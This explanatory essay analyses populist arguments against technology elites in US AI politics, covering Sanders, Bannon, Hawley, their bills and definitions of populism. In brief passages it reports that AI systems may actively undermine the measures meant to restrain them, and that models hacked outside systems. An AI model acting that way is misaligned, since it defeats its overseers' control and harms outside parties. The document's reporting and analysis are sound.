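# Populist appeals against technology elites in AI politics

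## What is a populist appeal, and how does it enter AI politics?

Populist appeals against technology elites are political arguments that justify limits on artificial intelligence by setting ordinary people against the wealthy owners, executives and investors of technology companies. Their best-known proponent on the American left is Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont. On the right it is Steve Bannon, who advised Donald Trump during his first term and now hosts the *War Room* podcast. Both appeared at an event in Washington on 15 September 2026. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, took this as a sign that AI was disrupting old alliances. Their policy proposals remain far apart, as Javaid and Huo (2026) noted the same day in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*.

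AI safety advocates, the people and groups who seek rules against catastrophic harm from AI, want some of the same limits as the populists, for their own reasons. Some advocates welcome the populists as new allies, while others fear that they will discredit the cause or divert it. Critics of the populists call them demagogues who are hostile to expertise. Whether populist appeals strengthen or weaken the democratic case for safety rules depends partly on evidence and partly on the meaning of a few words that people in this dispute use loosely, especially "populist".

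### Populism

In *The Populist Zeitgeist* (2004), the Dutch political scientist Cas Mudde gave the closest thing to a standard definition of populism. He called it an ideology that holds that society is divided into two uniform and hostile camps, "the pure people" and "the corrupt elite", and that politics should express the general will of the people. Scholars call this the ideational account because it treats populism as a set of ideas.

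In a later lecture, Mudde explained what the definition involves. Populism is "thin-centred", meaning that on its own it gives little idea of the world populists want. Nearly all populists therefore combine it with a fuller host ideology, usually nativism on the right and some form of socialism on the left, so two politicians can denounce the same billionaires and then ask for quite different laws. Populism also treats the people as one body with the same key interests and values. Pluralism, by contrast, holds that a people contains many legitimate interests, so nobody can claim to speak for all of it. Finally, populists draw the line between people and elite on moral grounds. They place a person in the elite for having the wrong values, not for having money, and Mudde observed that many populist leaders are very wealthy themselves.

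Jan-Werner Müller, a political theorist at Princeton, sets a stricter test. In *The Trump Era*, Müller (2017) argued that populists claim that they alone represent the real people. This claim implies that their rivals are crooks rather than opponents, and that citizens who disagree do not fully belong to the people. *Parsing populism*, his essay for the British think tank IPPR, contrasts populism with ordinary democratic protest. Groups that fight for inclusion have usually claimed "we are also the people", while populists claim that only they are.

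By this test Sanders is not a populist, and Müller said so in 2017. Yet *Identifying Fine-grained Forms of Populism in Political Discourse* (Chalkidis, Brandl and Aslanidis, 2025) lists him among the politicians who are routinely called populist. The disagreement is more about the test than about Sanders. Müller's test suits a judgment of a politician or movement over years. A weaker test works better for a single speech or argument: a populist appeal sets a virtuous people against a self-serving elite and claims to speak for the people, whoever makes it and whatever policy it supports. Someone who accepts every opponent as legitimate can still make such an appeal. Whether the speaker also claims that only they represent the people is a separate question, and it matters because Müller's case against populism rests largely on that claim.

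Two other schools define populism differently. The strategic school treats it as a way for an opportunistic leader to win power through direct ties to a mass of unorganised followers. The discursive school treats it as language that joins scattered grievances into one conflict between people and elite. The choice of definition matters less than one might expect when reading a speech. Jung, Chatterley and colleagues (2025) note in *Populism Meets AI* that all three schools now regard people-against-elite rhetoric as a distinctive mark of populism.

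Speeches vary in how much of that rhetoric they contain. Chalkidis and colleagues had students at Yale label about 15,000 sentences from 70 speeches of Trump's 2016 campaign, and counted a sentence as fully populist only if it both praised the people and attacked the elite. About 5.5% of the sentences attacked elites and 3.4% praised the people. Nearly 93% did neither, and the counts imply that only about 230 sentences, or 1.5%, did both. Jung and colleagues prefer to have a coder read the whole speech and give it one score from 0 to 2. Among their reference speeches, one by Tony Blair scores 0, one by Barack Obama 0.3, one by Ted Cruz 0.8, and one by Evo Morales, the former president of Bolivia, 2. A few populist lines can set the tone of a long speech, which counting sentences would miss, but they can also be incidental to it.

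### Popular policies and criticism of companies

A popular policy is not necessarily populist, though people often call it that. In a poll of Republican voters that Fortune (2026) reported in May, 79% wanted the government to test AI models before release, and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group that campaigns for such rules, conducted the poll, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Even if they are right, a senator could vote for testing and cite the poll without mentioning an elite. Being rash does not make a policy populist either. Müller's IPPR essay also rejects using "populist" to mean irresponsible, because the line between responsible and irresponsible policy is seldom clear and the policies people denounce in this way almost always benefit the worst-off.

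Criticism of corporate power is distinct from populism. The argument that an AI company lobbies too hard, controls too much of a market or hides its accidents is a claim about interests and power, and it requires no belief that everyone else is pure. As Müller remarks, citizens can read in any civics textbook that they should keep a watchful eye on the powerful. Aspen Institute Central Europe's *Populism and Technocracy in Twenty-First-Century Europe* describes criticism of elites as a necessary but not sufficient condition of populism. Populism also requires the idea of the people as a moral unit with a single voice.

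### Demagoguery and technocracy

In the dispute over AI, critics insult populists as demagogues, and populists respond by calling their critics technocrats.

Dictionaries differ somewhat on what a demagogue is. Econlib (2014), an economics site, compared several definitions. Merriam-Webster's demagogue makes false claims and promises and argues from emotion, while the Oxford definition requires only an appeal to popular desires and prejudices in place of rational argument. The Econlib post also raised the suspicion that a demagogue is just a persuasive opponent. Patricia Roberts-Miller (2012), a scholar of rhetoric, shares that suspicion in *Characteristics of Demagoguery* and considers the everyday use of the word worthless. Roberts-Miller instead studied cases in which communities had talked themselves into disaster. All of them involved a debate about how severely to punish some outgroup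 for the ingroup's problems. Neither strong emotion nor populism was essential. Demagoguery can include a great deal of data, and it often comes from elites.

Together, these accounts let us define demagoguery as winning support by inflaming fear or resentment with false or misleading claims, usually against a scapegoat. The requirement that the claims be false or misleading matters most, because it means people can check whether the charge of demagoguery is fair. An angry populist appeal is not demagoguery if its claims are accurate. The term may well apply, though, to a technology executive who calmly blames a foreign rival for everything on bad evidence.

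Technocracy is rule by people who hold power because of their expertise, and its defenders justify it by the quality of the decisions, not by popular consent. Caramani (2017), in *Will vs. Reason*, found that technocracy and populism share a good deal despite their apparent opposition. Technocrats ask voters to trust experts who work out the general interest by reasoning, while populists ask them to trust leaders who identify it with the will of the people. Both assume that there is one general interest, and that somebody can know it without the bargaining and accountability of party politics. Pluralists reject that assumption. A person can therefore dislike a populist speech about AI without agreeing to let engineers decide, or distrust the engineers without agreeing that a populist leader speaks for the nation.

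### AI populism

The writer Jasmine Sun gave the AI version of this politics its name in *AI populism's warning shots* (April 2026). She defined AI populism as a worldview in which AI is both a technology and "an elite political project to be resisted". Its adherents believe that out-of-touch billionaires make AI and push it onto an unwilling public for ends such as layoffs and surveillance. Sun deliberately leaves aside whether AI is useful. An AI populist can find ChatGPT handy, or grant that driverless taxis are somewhat safer, and still object to AI as a change in society that nobody asked for.

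Sun's definition is looser than Mudde's because it includes the people and the elite but does not require the people to be pure or to share one will. Sun also applies it widely, to residents who fight a data center near their homes, artists who hunt for AI use among their colleagues, campaigners drafting policy in Washington and, at the extreme, attacks such as those on the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The label may not fit all of these cases. A resident who objects to the noise or the electricity bill may have no opinion about elites, and Sun admitted to not knowing what motivated the attackers of Altman's home.

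Sun comes closest to Mudde on host ideologies. Sun argued that because nobody knows how fast AI will move, politicians can use it to justify whatever they already wanted, and that "because AI" has become the new "because China". Sanders uses it as a new reason for public health insurance or a tax on billionaires. The Pentagon, which is not a populist institution, has used it to justify controlling private companies. Sun noticed the change in Washington between visits in February and late March 2026. By the second visit, labor unions, environmentalists and social conservatives were all hurrying to produce AI plans. Sun attributed this to salience, meaning how much an issue matters to voters when they vote, as distinct from what they think about it.

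Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) offered a second explanation, centered on Trump, in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*. They argued that the 2025 debate had pitted humans against machines, a theme with some philosophical merit but little appeal to voters. They thought "populism versus institutionalism" described American politics better, and that Trump had upset this division by signing an order against state AI laws in December 2025. In their account, the order served economic elites at the expense of the consumers a populist president might have protected. That left the populist position open to others, and they saw people first taking it up in local fights over data centers in Maryland, Arizona, North Carolina and Michigan, where progressives and Trump voters were on the same side. Sanders and Schneier were also recommending a strategy, since they wanted candidates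 to campaign on the issue.

### One demand in three forms

Take the demand that someone test advanced AI models before companies release them. A supporter can make a plain policy argument, which rests on what the models can do and on who is competent to check them:

> The most capable AI models can help a user find flaws in the software that runs hospitals and power grids. A federal agency with the right technical staff should test each of these models before release and have the power to delay any that fail.

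The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) follows this pattern in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026). It lists what reviewers should look for, including autonomous AI research and influence operations, and proposes that CAISI, the government's existing center for testing AI, lend its expertise until Congress creates a dedicated agency.

The same supporter might make a conflict-of-interest argument:

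> The companies that build these models also decide whether the models are safe to sell. They gain by releasing early, while much of the harm from a mistake falls on others. Someone who does not profit from the release should do the testing.

In a statement of June 2026 the president of the Future of Life Institute (2026) leaned this way, declaring that "just trust the companies" had never been a viable policy. And the supporter might make a populist argument, here with the populist words in bold:

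> **Decent, hard-working** Americans never agreed to be test subjects for a few billionaires **who despise them**. Somebody must test these machines before their release. **The people have spoken, and Washington must obey them and not the elite.**

The bold words describe the people as virtuous and united in a single will, describe the elite as contemptuous, and present the speaker's demand as the people's command. "Billionaires" is not bold because it only describes wealth, and "never agreed" is not bold because any democrat may complain about missing consent. Without the bold words, the passage is a complaint that a few rich people are imposing a risk on others, which is close to the conflict-of-interest argument. If the speaker added a sentence such as "Any senator who votes no is not one of us", they would be making the exclusive claim that Müller requires.

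Each form also depends on different evidence. The plain policy argument fails if tests cannot detect the dangers in question. The conflict-of-interest argument holds even if every executive is honest, but it weakens if companies bear the full cost of their accidents. The populist argument holds only if its claims about public opinion and the elite's motives are true, though testing may still be a good idea even if both are false.

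Real documents mix the three forms. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in May 2026 more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, signed a letter asking the president to require government testing and approval of the most powerful models. Humans First, a conservative group, organised the letter, and WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems* counted around three dozen church leaders among the signatories. Extracts in the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) contain all three forms. The signatories made a plain policy argument when they compared AI with nuclear materials and aircraft, which governments already control or certify. They made a conflict-of-interest argument when they wrote that "we cannot trust these companies to police themselves". Their protest against "allowing unelected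 elites to experiment on the public" is mildly populist, because it sets an elite against the public but does not claim that the signatories alone speak for that public.

### Superintelligence, loss of control and "moratorium"

The safety rules at issue often concern systems more powerful than those now on sale. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human cognitive ability in every area. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, uses a slightly weaker definition, AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

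Loss of control is the danger that safety advocates most often attach to such systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people may passively hand over control, or AI systems may actively undermine the measures meant to restrain them. There is evidence that present systems already do the latter in certain scenarios, with limited ability. A populist who demands that the people take back control from Silicon Valley is objecting to which humans are in charge, and that objection would remain even if every AI system obeyed its owners perfectly.

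"Moratorium" causes more confusion, because it has two opposite meanings in AI politics. A state-law moratorium is a federal ban on state AI laws, which the AI industry favours and populists oppose. Nathan Sanders and Schneier recount that Congress rejected one almost unanimously in 2025. Trump's December order then pursued a similar end by directing the administration to sue states and withhold their funds. A data-center moratorium is a halt to building the computing facilities that AI runs on. Many populists want one, but Sun's friends in AI object that it would merely send construction abroad. A politician can consistently oppose the first kind and support the second, so the phrase "backs an AI moratorium" is ambiguous unless the kind is specified.

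Some people stretch the word "moratorium" further. The Future of Life Institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Its signatories, who included Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, another safety group, called this a "Superintelligence Moratorium". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said that it was not even "a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The statement defers to both experts and the public, which neither a strict technocrat nor a strict populist would do.

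### Timeline, July 2025 to November 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | The Senate rejects the state-law moratorium |
| 22 October 2025 | The Future of Life Institute launches the Statement on Superintelligence |
| December 2025 | Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws |
| 4 March 2026 | Conservative, progressive and civil-society groups issue joint "pro-human" principles on AI |
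| April 2026 | Attackers target Altman's home; Sun defines AI populism |
| May 2026 | Humans First sends its letter to Trump; Trump backs away from a planned executive order on AI |
| June 2026 | Trump signs an order for a voluntary framework of government review before release |
| 15 September 2026 | Bernie Sanders and Bannon appear at the same event in Washington |
| 3 November 2026 | Midterm elections choose the Congress that sits from January 2027 |

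## What do right-wing populists say about AI and the people who build it?

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has made the fullest case against the AI industry on the American right. He made it in Washington on 4 September 2025 at the National Conservatism Conference (NatCon), a yearly meeting of nationalist and religious conservatives close to Trump's movement. Other right-wing populists use parts of the same argument, and some of these are much better supported than others.

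### The common man and the transhumanists

Hawley opened with Gilgamesh, the king in a Mesopotamian epic who searches for a plant that restores youth, finds it and loses it to a serpent. For Hawley the moral is that humans are creatures and not gods, and the "tech barons of Silicon Valley" have failed to learn it. He calls them transhumanists, meaning people who want technology to carry humans past the limits of the body, including death. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

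1. The American republic rests on the worth and the liberty of the common man.
2. Transhumanism holds the common man in contempt, because it aims to overcome the ordinary limits and bodily work that make up his life.
3. This ideology, more than money, drives the race to build AI.
4. AI, as companies now develop it, takes work and power from ordinary people and strengthens those who are already the most powerful.
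5. Undirected AI therefore undermines the republic, and government must direct it.

Step 1 combines a moral claim about equality with a reading of American history, and most of Hawley's opponents would accept it. He bases the moral claim on religion, arguing that because there is one God, no class of men may rule the rest, but an atheist can believe in the same equality for other reasons. The Gilgamesh story depends more on religion, because a listener who sees nothing good in mortality will find no reason in the speech to object to longer lives.

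For evidence of the contempt in step 2, Hawley relies on Julian Huxley, the English biologist and eugenicist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. Huxley wrote that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings", and Hawley takes the few to be a future ruling class. That reading is strained, because Huxley also wrote in the same essay that the human species can transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity". Step 3 needs evidence about the people who run AI companies today, and Huxley's views would provide little even if Hawley had read him correctly. Hawley quotes none of these people endorsing transhumanism. He says that only "the less cautious" state the real motive, while many others "quietly believe" it, a claim that cannot be checked if they keep the belief to themselves.

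Step 4 is mostly factual, and Hawley offers more support for it. He said that one chief executive had predicted that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. He gave no name, but Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had made such a forecast in May 2025. Hawley treats it as a confession from the industry. Amodei knows the product, but he was forecasting job losses, not measuring them, and he has his own reasons to think AI is powerful because he raises money to build it. Hawley also said that self-driving vehicles would put 3.5 million truckers out of work "near instantly", but gave no evidence for the speed. UnHerd (2025) led its report of the speech with his most dramatic prediction, a caste system in which genetically modified humans rule everyone else. He offered no evidence for this prediction, which depends more on genetic engineering than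 on AI.

Hawley's evidence about harm that has already happened is stronger. An internal document at Meta, Facebook's owner, had permitted the company's chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children. Hawley also argued that smartphones and social media had moved power "from us to them" by collecting people's data without real consent. Phone users will recognize this data collection, though how much power it involves is open to dispute.

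Late in the speech, Hawley said that "AI is fulfilling transhumanist goals whatever its boosters may believe." If the effects are bad whatever the builders believe, he can drop steps 2 and 3 and keep his conclusion, but he would lose the populist claim that an elite despises the people. The speech is plainly a populist appeal, but it is less clear whether it passes Müller's stricter test. Hawley declared that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist", which places transhumanists outside the nation. However, he did not say the same of senators who disagree with him about AI, and he ended by describing citizens who rule themselves "together, as equals".

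He wants to guarantee every American a vocation and to reserve most jobs for humans, including driving, making contracts and advising on critical medical treatment. He would give people property rights in their data and repeal Section 230, the law that shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post. Companies would have to report each worker they replace with a machine, and chatbots would have to meet standards that protect minors. The government would inspect the most advanced AI systems. States would stay free to pass their own AI laws, a freedom the Senate had protected that summer by rejecting the moratorium on such laws.

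Someone who has never heard of Huxley could support government inspection, but reserving jobs for humans depends far more on Hawley's moral premises. If driverless trucks prove safer and cheaper than human drivers, the case against them must rest on what the work means to the driver. Hawley accepts this, and he believes that a man with no work to do is not free.

### From the speech to the bills

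*Hawley Op-Ed* (Hawley, 2026), published in *The Free Press* in June 2026, opens with a local dispute over a data center and does not mention transhumanism. In Festus, a Missouri river city of about 14,000 people, hundreds of residents packed a school gymnasium to ask what the $6 billion project would do to their energy bills, land values and water. The council approved it anyway. A few weeks later, by Hawley's account, voters removed every incumbent who was up for re-election.

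The tone is also milder. Hawley now calls AI "a tool that can be used for good or for ill" and concedes that automation in one field may create work in another. He complains that the people harmed by the transition are not the people promoting it. He rejects a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, because work gives a person independence and a place in a community as well as wages. He wants binding rules for data centers that make companies supply their own power and protect residential electricity rates and local water. He now describes the elite as a "technocratic oligarchy" of venture capitalists and engineers who want to set the rules, rather than as a sect seeking immortality.

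Hawley's evidence is more concrete here than in the speech, but he sometimes stretches it. He cites a report that nearly one in five American workers think AI or automation is likely to replace them, which measures worry rather than job losses. He also says a Senate committee's 22–0 vote for his child-safety bill, the GUARD Act, shows "where the country stands", though the vote records only the positions of 22 senators.

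Hawley's bills are more modest than his speech, though most of them correspond to something he proposed in it.

| Bill | What it would do | Related proposal in the 2025 speech |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Punish companies whose AI products solicit children sexually or coach them toward self-harm | Standards to protect minors |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for dangers that include loss of control | Government inspection |
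| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Make employers report job losses linked to AI | Reports on replaced workers |
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act | Let people sue companies that use their data or creative work without consent | Property rights in data |
| AI LEAD Act | Apply product liability to AI systems | A right to sue, in part |
| GRID Act | Make data centers bring their own power and disclose their utility use | None |

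None of the six would reserve a job for a human. They rest mainly on arguments about incentives and accidents, which don't depend on claims about billionaires' secret motives. At a hearing on 30 September 2026, after AI companies had disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems, Hawley compared AI agents to any other product. If a reckless design crashes a hospital's emergency room, he said, the people who made it should be responsible. Under his plan, described in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), developers would be responsible for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, and both would face criminal penalties for hacking. The next day, Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reported that Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced the bill.

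The risk-evaluation bill comes closest to what AI safety advocates want. Roll Call listed the "adverse AI incidents" it covers, which range from loss of control to the erosion of civil liberties and healthy labor markets. A technical agency could test for loss of control in a laboratory, but it would need quite different staff to judge harm to civil liberties and labor markets. Including both shows how Hawley fits safety regulation into a wider program for workers. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes a letter in which he and his co-sponsor, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, pressed for a vote. They cited the hacking incidents and made the conflict-of-interest argument that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

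After heavy Republican losses in the November 2026 midterms, Hawley went further on data centers and urged his party to pass a moratorium while it still held the Senate. The economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek (*Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?*, 2026) that Hawley had found a real problem, since companies should not pass infrastructure costs to ordinary customers, but that a national halt was "a blunt and economically costly response". Hawley's GRID Act supports that objection. If the act worked, new data centers would no longer raise household electricity bills, so a moratorium would need some other justification, such as water, noise or a wish to slow AI itself.

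### Bannon and DeSantis

Steve Bannon's case against the people who build AI is more about loyalty and money than mortality. In his closing remarks at NatCon, he said AI could have "tremendous upsides", but called the downside a bottomless pit that nobody understands. According to Nguyen's report for The Verge, *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech*, he then described AI's builders as "a bunch of folks on the spectrum in Silicon Valley" and questioned their dedication to the United States, because some of them talk of belonging to a network and not a country. "I don't want them making decisions for the American people," he said, to applause. The gibe about autism is irrelevant to whether they should decide, and the charge of disloyalty blames a whole industry for what a few people say. His objection to their making these decisions doesn't depend on either claim, because neither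 patriotism nor social skills would give them a better right to decide for everyone.

Bannon calls the people who build AI "AI oligarchs" and says that Silicon Valley does not care about "the little guy". In September 2026, at the Washington event where Bernie Sanders also spoke, he said the chief executives want to "socialize all the risk", with bailouts if necessary, and keep the gains. Readers can test this claim about incentives by checking who pays for accidents and who lobbies against liability.

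Bannon differs from Hawley over who should act. He thinks legislation will be complicated and slow, and *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that he would prefer Trump to take executive action. In the letter he signed in May 2026, he likewise asked the president, not Congress, to require testing. An executive order is quicker than a statute, but the president has to be willing to issue it. Fortune reported that month that technology billionaires had persuaded Trump to abandon a planned order on AI. In September, a day before Bannon spoke, Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as "a hoax".

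The usual argument against restraint is that China would win the AI race. Bannon's China policy could answer this, though he did not present it that way. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported his view that the United States should isolate China, decouple from it entirely and send hundreds of thousands of Chinese students home, because the Communist Party needs their technical expertise. If this held China back, America would have less reason to hurry. But the students would take their training with them.

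Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, has also broken with Trump over AI. After Trump posted in September 2026 that he was the only "guardrail" AI needed, DeSantis continued to ask for controls (Turner, *Trump says he's the only 'guardrail' needed for AI data centers*, 2026). Asking for controls does not make a politician a populist, and in Florida people on Trump's own side ask for them too. Byron Donalds, the candidate Trump backed to succeed DeSantis, offered a plan to protect local water and electricity from data centers, but he described the data centers as "more than willing" to cover the extra costs (Fortune, *Trump-backed hopeful to succeed DeSantis unveils plan to protect local water, electricity*, 2026). Hawley wants much the same protection but expects the companies to resist it.

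### The quarrel with the technology right

Trump's coalition also includes the investors and executives whom these men attack. Populists and the "tech right" worked together to return him to the White House, but by January 2026 they were competing for his attention. The journalist Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell counted four coalitions around the president, according to Perrotta (2026), in *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon*. One, led by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, wanted faster AI development, and the other three opposed it. Bannon told Mitchell (2026), in *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*, that this was "by far the most brutal fight" in Washington.

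The division was already visible on the day of Hawley's speech. That evening, a few blocks away, Trump hosted a dinner for two dozen technology leaders. Sam Altman thanked him for being "pro-business, pro-innovation", and Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta was under investigation by Hawley, sat beside Trump. WORLD's *The right’s looming war over AI* presented the speech and the dinner as evidence of a widening rift between the tech right and social conservatives.

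The sharpest confrontation came on the conference's first day, after Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, a data-analysis company with large government contracts, argued on a panel that technology founders were as heroic as the Founding Fathers. Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, took the microphone to reply. Earlier that day, he had called for a holy war on AI developers, describing them as "traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith". According to Nguyen, Miller told Sankar that the AI industry shared almost nothing with national conservatism. He said its people were "globalist, secular, liberal, feminized transhumanists" who wanted mass unemployment and a communism based on universal basic income, and who saw humanity as a "bootloader" (a small program whose only function is to start a bigger one) for superintelligence.

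Some of this rhetoric presents warnings as if they were wishes. Amodei presented his jobs forecast as a danger for which governments should prepare. The bootloader image goes back at least to 2014, when Elon Musk wrote that he hoped humans were not just a bootloader. Miller's attack has some basis, since a few people in AI, including the computer scientist Richard Sutton, have argued that humanity should accept machines as its successors. But Miller generalizes from those few to "the AI industry," just as Hawley generalizes from Huxley.

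Sankar agreed that Silicon Valley's secular culture had filled a "God-shaped hole" with faith in artificial general intelligence, but he denied that the technology implied a transhumanist future. He described AI as an American tool for enterprising people. His reply separates what the builders believe from what their product does, but it does not address who gains power from the product.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House who also spoke at NatCon, traced the hostility to an older grievance among conservatives, who believed that technology companies had colluded to silence them. Ball thought they had long been right, but he worried about where the grievance was leading. He told Nguyen that one can discuss how to make chatbots safer for children, but not with someone whose real aim is a "religious war against technology and technologists".

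On policy, the two sides divide most clearly over China. Michael Toscano, who directs a family-policy initiative on technology, complained at NatCon that the government, in arguing for speed, was asking Americans to give up everything, including a happier future for their children, to beat China. He suggested that conservatives learn from labor unions. Most Republicans in Congress have not followed him. Roll Call noted that at Hawley's 2026 hearing, fellow Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China. The day before the hearing, Trump had met AI executives and announced voluntary safety commitments that he called "morally binding".

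Some in the industry take the populist threat seriously. In March 2026, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, warned of a "horseshoe effect" in which left and right agree only that the state should nationalize people in his industry. He thought this would become inevitable if AI companies took away white-collar workers' livelihoods (Fortune, 2026). Karp, then, sees an economic cause for the anger that Miller expresses in religious terms.

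### The charge of caricature

Pro-technology conservatives answered Hawley within a day. In *Luddite's lament*, Pethokoukis (2025) wrote that Hawley had reduced the AI revolution to "a transhumanist plot by Silicon Valley elites" against working people. Pethokoukis recalled that in 2019 Hawley had complained that American innovation was too small and called for cures for diseases and journeys to the stars. Since then, he argued, the industry had restored American spaceflight, produced a pandemic vaccine and built AI models that might help with the rest.

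The American Conservative's *The Severe Downsides of ‘Transhumanism’ Paranoia* objected from further inside the movement, calling transhumanism "a fringe notion" that conservatives had made into an enemy because they missed having communism to oppose. It considered rich men who take a hundred pills a day to live longer odd but harmless. It also complained that the word covers both such habits and technological growth in general. Rachel Bovard's opening speech at NatCon illustrates the problem by defining transhumanism as the belief that technology can enhance human capacities beyond their current limits, which would include most inventors.

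Steps 2 and 3 of Hawley's argument can fairly be called a caricature, because he shows that a transhumanist ideology exists but not that it drives the industry. That criticism doesn't apply to step 4, because a company can concentrate power and eliminate jobs with no ideology beyond profit. His later op-ed and bills relied mostly on step 4.

The policy gap is also narrower than the insults suggest. The American Conservative accepted Hawley's proposals on data security and child protection, and some basic rules against a machine takeover. It called his limits on automation "idiotic", arguing that America would need fewer migrants if robots picked fruit and AI wrote the code that employers now give to foreign workers on temporary visas. Hawley expects similar machines to replace truckers, bank staff and factory workers. The magazine does not explain why employers would automate only the migrants'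 jobs.

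## What do left-wing populists say, and what would their bills do?

Bernie Sanders bases his case against the AI industry on who owns it, rather than on transhumanism. He argues that some of the richest people in the world are building AI and stand to collect most of the wealth and power it yields, while workers will bear the harm. Congress has made no rules to prevent this, so Sanders wants to slow the technology down until it does. On this basis, he has written a bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York that would halt the construction of data centers, and another with Representative Greg Casar of Texas that would ban superintelligence.

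### Sanders's argument

The argument works even if AI is a good technology. At Stanford University in February 2026, Sanders called AI and robotics "neither good nor bad" and asked whether a handful of billionaires or the general public would benefit from them, Gambino reported in *‘Slow this thing down’*. But the argument does depend on AI bringing large and rapid change, because Congress could tax the profits from an ordinary product afterwards. Sanders expects "the most profound technological revolution in world history", as he put it in *Artificial Intelligence*, his Senate speech of 25 February 2026, and he thinks that rules made after such a change would come too late.

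Bernie Sanders's staff on the Senate's labor committee used ChatGPT to estimate that automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade. The socialist magazine Jacobin repeated the figure in *Bernie and AOC Pump the Brakes on Artificial Intelligence*. The estimate is at best a guess about which tasks AI could do, and it is little help in predicting which workers employers would dismiss.

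Sanders usually attributes Congress's failure to act on AI to inattention rather than industry capture. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* reports his complaint that Congress had done "virtually nothing" to control AI, and Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* quotes his fear that it is "totally unprepared". At Stanford he said the American people were unprepared too, which is an unusual claim for a populist to make.

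The suspicion of capture comes from his older complaint that wealthy donors own American politics, and the AI industry has given him new examples. The Inquirer reported that committees with industry money planned to spend tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 elections. One of them, backed by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, was campaigning against supporters of strict regulation. But Anthropic had given $20 million to a group on the other side, so the industry's money does not all support one policy. The choice of diagnosis affects the remedy, because an inattentive Congress might use a delay to write good rules, while a captured one would write weak rules and treat the issue as settled.

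### The executives as witnesses

Sanders takes much of his evidence from the people he accuses. At Stanford he read out industry leaders' predictions of automation. The data-center bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), opens with a long list of such predictions as findings of Congress. Elon Musk predicts that AI and robots will replace all jobs. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, expects most white-collar work to be automated within 12 to 18 months. Jim Farley, the head of Ford, expects half of America's white-collar jobs to go within a decade. The bill also gives the net worths of Musk, Jeff Bezos, Bill Gates, Larry Ellison and Mark Zuckerberg, which range from $101 billion for Gates to $826.6 billion for Musk. These sums identify the speakers as an elite, which makes the list a populist appeal as well as a set of forecasts, but they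 are not evidence about AI.

This is effective rhetoric because an industry cannot easily dismiss warnings from its own leaders, but the list is uneven as evidence. The strongest item is probably Bezos's reported plan to replace at least 600,000 of Amazon's warehouse workers with robots, since Amazon controls its own warehouses. Forecasts from people who sell AI are weaker, for the reasons that apply to Amodei's. Some of the quotations are not warnings, such as Musk's prediction, which continues with the promise that "Working will be optional". Geoffrey Hinton has no product to sell, but his estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity is a personal judgment.

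In a second group of quotations, executives ask for regulation or a slowdown. According to the bill itself, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both said they would support slowing down if other countries did too. Their statements are a better argument for an international agreement than for a halt in the United States alone.

Sanders and Casar based their case for the September bill on AI companies' promises rather than on predictions. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their systems outpaced their safeguards, and that none had taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. This is a good conflict-of-interest argument, but it needs a qualification because Sam Altman announced in 2026 that OpenAI had temporarily paused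 some training, as Axios noted in *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*.

### The data-center moratorium

In December 2025, Sanders became the first member of Congress to demand a data-center moratorium, which he said would give "democracy a chance to catch up". He introduced the Senate bill on 25 March 2026. Ocasio-Cortez followed in June with a House version, which had nine Democratic co-sponsors according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

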